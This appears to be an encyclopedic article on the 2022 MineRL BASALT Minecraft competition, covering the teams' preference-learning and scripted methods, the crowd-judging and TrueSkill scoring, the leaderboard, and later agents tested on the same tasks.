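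KABasalt, from the Forschungszentrum Informatik in Karlsruhe, had a similar plan. It would start with imitation and preference learning from the demonstrations, then collect people's comparisons and train a reward model on them. By the end of the contest, the team had mainly connected VPT to Imitation and Stable-Baselines3, two software libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, and built policies and reward models from the VPT network that the libraries could use. Milani and colleagues list incompatible interfaces among many obstacles and say the team was still developing its solution in 2023. Its prize is therefore not evidence that the full method works in Minecraft.

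A plan similar to KABasalt's later worked in another game. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) describes an agent for Bleeding Edge, a team combat game on the Xbox, that its developers trained first with imitation and then with preferences. They found that building the reward model from the already trained agent helped. Both BASALT teams had intended to do the same with VPT.

### What became of KAIROS's method

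Members of KAIROS published a related algorithm the next year in *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023). They say their contest entry inspired it, though they changed most of the parts. DIP-RL keeps the Bradley–Terry reward and reinforcement learning with demonstrations mixed in, but it replaces VPT with a smaller image network and drops the IQ-Learn term. It also needs no human comparisons, because it pairs a piece of a demonstration with a piece of the agent's play and assumes that a person would prefer the demonstration.

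This saves people a lot of time and avoids asking them to choose between two bad clips early in training. But the assumption becomes less accurate as the agent improves. If the agent ever chopped wood as well as the demonstrators, the algorithm would still mark its play as worse.

The researchers tested DIP-RL on chopping trees, with a maximum of four logs per episode. They used 25 demonstrations, started every episode from the same point, and cut the possible key combinations from 8,641 to 24. In its best episode, DIP-RL collected all four logs, as the human players always did. But a simpler method called SQIL averaged 13.8% more logs per episode than DIP-RL. SQIL gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step of the agent's own play a reward of 0, so it needs neither preferences nor a learned reward model. DIP-RL averaged about two and a half times as many logs as an agent that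 received the game's true reward but no demonstrations.

Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL's reward kept changing during training, which made learning less stable. They also argue that a learned reward could eventually capture finer differences than SQIL's rewards of one or zero, since it can give the agent credit for playing well. Tree-chopping is a poor test of that advantage because a program can count the logs.

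## How people judged the agents and what the ranking showed

While the contest was open, teams got only rough feedback. For each task, an organizer watched one recording of a team's agent and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant it played like a random agent, 2 like the baseline and 5 like a person. Under AIcrowd's rules, these grades did not count toward the final ranking, which was based on paid judges' comparisons of pairs of recordings.

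### Two recordings, one choice

Every agent played each task in the same worlds, so the two recordings in a comparison always started from the same spot. The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Milani and colleagues report that judges needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%. They also had to pass a short Minecraft test, with questions such as which creatures can hurt the player and which blocks drop an item when mined by hand.

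A judge read the task description and watched the two recordings side by side. They answered factual questions, such as whether each player created a waterfall, and comparative ones, such as which player chose the better spot and which seemed more human. Then they picked the better player overall, or called a draw, and explained the choice in at least 100 characters.

The waterfall form mistakenly listed throwing a snowball as the way players took their picture. That was the 2021 method, and in 2022 players pressed Escape. A judge waiting for a snowball might have marked down a good picture. But the form also included a question about whether the player ended the video facing the waterfall, so the mistake probably had little effect.

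The organizers read the explanations and threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers, none of whom gave more than about a tenth of the total. In BEDD, the later paper on the contest's data, Milani and colleagues put the cost at $14,849, slightly more than the $14,000 in prizes for the top three teams. The judging ran from November 2022 to January 2023, so the results were still preliminary at the conference session on 6 December.

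### From answers to scores

TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, converted the answers into a rating for each agent on each task. A rating has a mean, which is the best estimate of the agent's skill, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. After a comparison, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls, and the change is bigger if the result is surprising or the rating is still uncertain. A draw moves the two means closer together. The system can also rank two agents that were never compared directly, using their results against common opponents.

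The judging site favoured pairs whose result would reduce the uncertainty most. BEDD counts 17 agents in the pool: 13 teams, the baseline, an agent that acted at random, and two organizers playing as expert humans. The 3,049 answers gave each agent an average of about 90 comparisons per task.

The organizers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's mean rating on a task, while μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of x across all agents. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20, 25 and 30 for caves, and 24.9, 25 and 25.1 for animal pens. Dividing by the standard deviations, 5 and 0.1, would give scores of −1, 0 and 1 on both tasks, so a trivial difference in pen-building would count as much as a large one in cave-finding. The floor of 1 does not change the cave scores but shrinks the pen scores to −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

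This rule seems to have decided the 2021 contest. Teams made so little progress on houses that year that their scores on Shah and colleagues' leaderboard range only from −0.12 to 0.18. If each task's scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, which removes the effect of the floor, KAIROS drops from first place to fourth and the second-placed team, obsidian, wins easily. That result would hardly have been fairer, because TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single entry was around 0.7, more than twice the range of the house scores. The floor probably changed nothing in 2022, because including two skilled people and a random agent spread the ratings widely.

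### The leaderboard

Milani and colleagues published scores for eleven of the teams. These are the main rows:

| Agent | Average | Caves | Houses | Waterfalls | Animal pens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.18 | 0.43 | −0.20 |
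| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.41 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.29 | −1.14 |

GoUp's four scores (0.31, 1.21, 0.28 and 1.11) add up to 2.91 and average 0.73. The text of the retrospective gives the team's overall score as 2.09, which matches neither number and is probably a mistake.

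The retrospective also reports that 11 teams scored higher than the baselines, but only eight teams on its leaderboard did, the last by 0.01. The figure of 11 is probably the total number of teams on the leaderboard. The corresponding figure for 2021 is 10, the number of teams on that year's leaderboard, but only seven of them beat the baseline.

GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and house tasks, where its scripts could do the building. UniTeam was better at finding caves. UniTeam led voggite by only 0.07, so a second round of judging might well have swapped them. Shah and colleagues had said the same of the top three in 2021.

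The two human players scored far higher than every agent on every task. GoUp's average score was 1.44 below the weaker player's, a larger gap than the 1.05 between GoUp and the baseline. No agent came close to the human-level play required for the $100,000 award.

### Comparing 2022 with 2021

GoUp's 0.73 is not on the same scale as the 0.67 that won in 2021, because a score only gives an agent's position relative to the others in that year's pool. The 2021 scores average zero across ten teams and the baseline. The 2022 pool also contained two people, who pull everyone else's scores down, and a random agent, which pushes them up. The baseline's score fell from −0.21 to −0.32, even though the 2022 version started from VPT and the 2021 version had to learn to walk.

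The recordings are better evidence of progress. Milani and colleagues report that all the 2022 entries could navigate the Minecraft world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

Draws also became less common than in 2021, when the draw rate was 80% according to the retrospective. In 2022, judges called a draw in 28% of cave comparisons, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both pens and houses. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the change of judges, from hired contractors to Mechanical Turk workers, may explain the fall. The 2022 pool may also have contributed because it included people and a random agent, which are easy to tell apart and were not on the 2021 leaderboard.

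### Waterfalls in the wrong place

GoUp's 1.21 for waterfalls was the highest score by any agent on any task. In BEDD's analysis of the detailed questions, which covers six of the competitors, GoUp created waterfalls at nearly the same rate as the two people but struggled on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. The team had trained a detector for mountain tops and could script the pouring of the water, but it apparently had no good way to judge how good a view was.

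No agent beat the human players on any of the factors in the analysis. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on every factor except avoiding harm to the village, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages anything, so a good score on that factor doesn't necessarily show skill.

They also ran a sentiment-analysis program over the judges' written reasons. It classed about 92% of the explanations as positive in comparisons involving a human player, 74% in those involving GoUp and 63% in those involving the random agent. GoUp and the random agent had very different ratings, but the difference in sentiment between them was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the tone of an explanation is evidently a much cruder measure than the judge's choice.

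### Whether the ranking rewarded the intended methods

The organizers wanted to promote fine-tuning from human feedback, but the winner relied heavily on hand-written code. The two entries built around preference learning, KAIROS and KABasalt, finished ninth and last of the eleven teams on the leaderboard, just below the organizers' own baseline.

The 2021 winner, KAIROS, had used a design very like GoUp's: a walking policy trained by imitation, a classifier trained on about 82,000 hand-labelled images, and a state machine that switched between the policy and a set of scripts. When the classifier gave a high probability that the agent was in a cave, for example, a script ended the episode. In 2022 KAIROS replaced this design with preference learning and finished ninth.

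This is weak evidence against preference learning itself, because KAIROS averaged only 0.04 below the baseline and beat it on caves and houses, and KABasalt had not finished building its method.

A more discouraging result came from NotYourRL, the team that placed third in 2021. It trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Training an agent on that reward brought no visible improvement, so the team submitted one trained by imitation alone. But the team had run short of time and used fixed rules instead of human judges to decide which clip was preferred. For example, a person's clip always beat the agent's, and a later clip beat an earlier one. A model can learn to predict these choices without learning what makes a good waterfall.

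Milani and colleagues accept that entrants can usually find a way to rank high without following a contest's intent. The organizers of the MineRL Diamond contests, a related series with a programmed reward, had tried to prevent this with strict rules, but they then had to check every entry for compliance and keep explaining what the rules allowed. BASALT allowed any method and used research prizes to reward work that served the contest's aim. Before voting on the prizes, each adviser read a description of the approaches, watched the agents play and could look up their scores. The advisers generally preferred ambitious, elegant ideas, even when the agents did badly. UniTeam received two votes, KABasalt two and KAIROS one.

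At $1,000 a vote, UniTeam earned $6,000 in all, only $1,000 less than GoUp. Preference learning was still a poor financial choice for a team picking its method in advance, because KABasalt's two votes were worth less than the third-place prize.

The organizers also recommend giving entrants more varied baselines. The only one they supplied used behavioural cloning, and a working example of preference learning could have saved the KABasalt team much of its effort.

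Averaging over four tasks did not favour general methods over code written for one task, although Shah and colleagues had hoped it would. Perhaps this was because entrants knew all four tasks in advance and could write a script for each.

How far the ranking fell short of its aim depends on what counts as human feedback. If demonstrations and hand-made image labels both count, all of the top three entries used it. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* notes that UniTeam's agent ranked above every other learning-based entry. GoUp was the only one of the three to fine-tune the VPT model itself, though only for walking.

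### Later agents on the same tasks

No agent has yet matched people across the four tasks, although one has come close at finding caves. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system called Mirror on the contest's worlds. Mirror uses two networks. The first, trained on videos of people playing, generates a short video of what a player would do next. The second works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that video.

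The second network starts with no training on the controls. It predicts an action, the agent carries it out, and the network trains on what happened, so even a failed attempt provides data on what some action does. Meanwhile, the first network makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up. Five hours of gameplay were enough to produce the results below. The researchers also tried a version whose second network had learned from recordings of people's actions.

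| Agent | Caves | Waterfalls | Animal pens | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, trained on people's actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained on its own play | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT, fine-tuned by behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each task had only 11 worlds, so Mirror's 91% for caves means ten successes, and one more or fewer would change the figure by nine points. That is too few attempts to distinguish its success rate from the 95% that people achieved. Success also only meant entering a cave or ravine. The contest used judges' preferences to define human-level play, but Ryu and colleagues did not ask judges to compare the agents.

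To pass the waterfall task, an agent had to pour the water and end with the waterfall in view, even if the picture was dull. GoUp's 36% pass rate fits BEDD's finding that it could make waterfalls but not photograph them. Ryu and colleagues describe it emptying the bucket and then stopping underwater. GoUp's houses passed almost as often as people's did, but the 2022 judges, who also considered style and location, scored them 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the two people.

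Every learned agent in the comparison, including four other recent Minecraft agents, scored zero on pens and houses. General-purpose models have done much better at other tasks in the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four AI players that beat the game without human-written tools or instructions about how to play. However, beating Minecraft means killing a dragon, which a program can easily check.

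Milani and colleagues hoped that researchers would use BEDD's answers to train automated judges, which could give quick estimates between rounds of human judging. No one seems to have published a test of such a judge on the four tasks. A good judge would make progress easier to measure, but developers could also use it as a reward function, which is why the organizers had relied on people.
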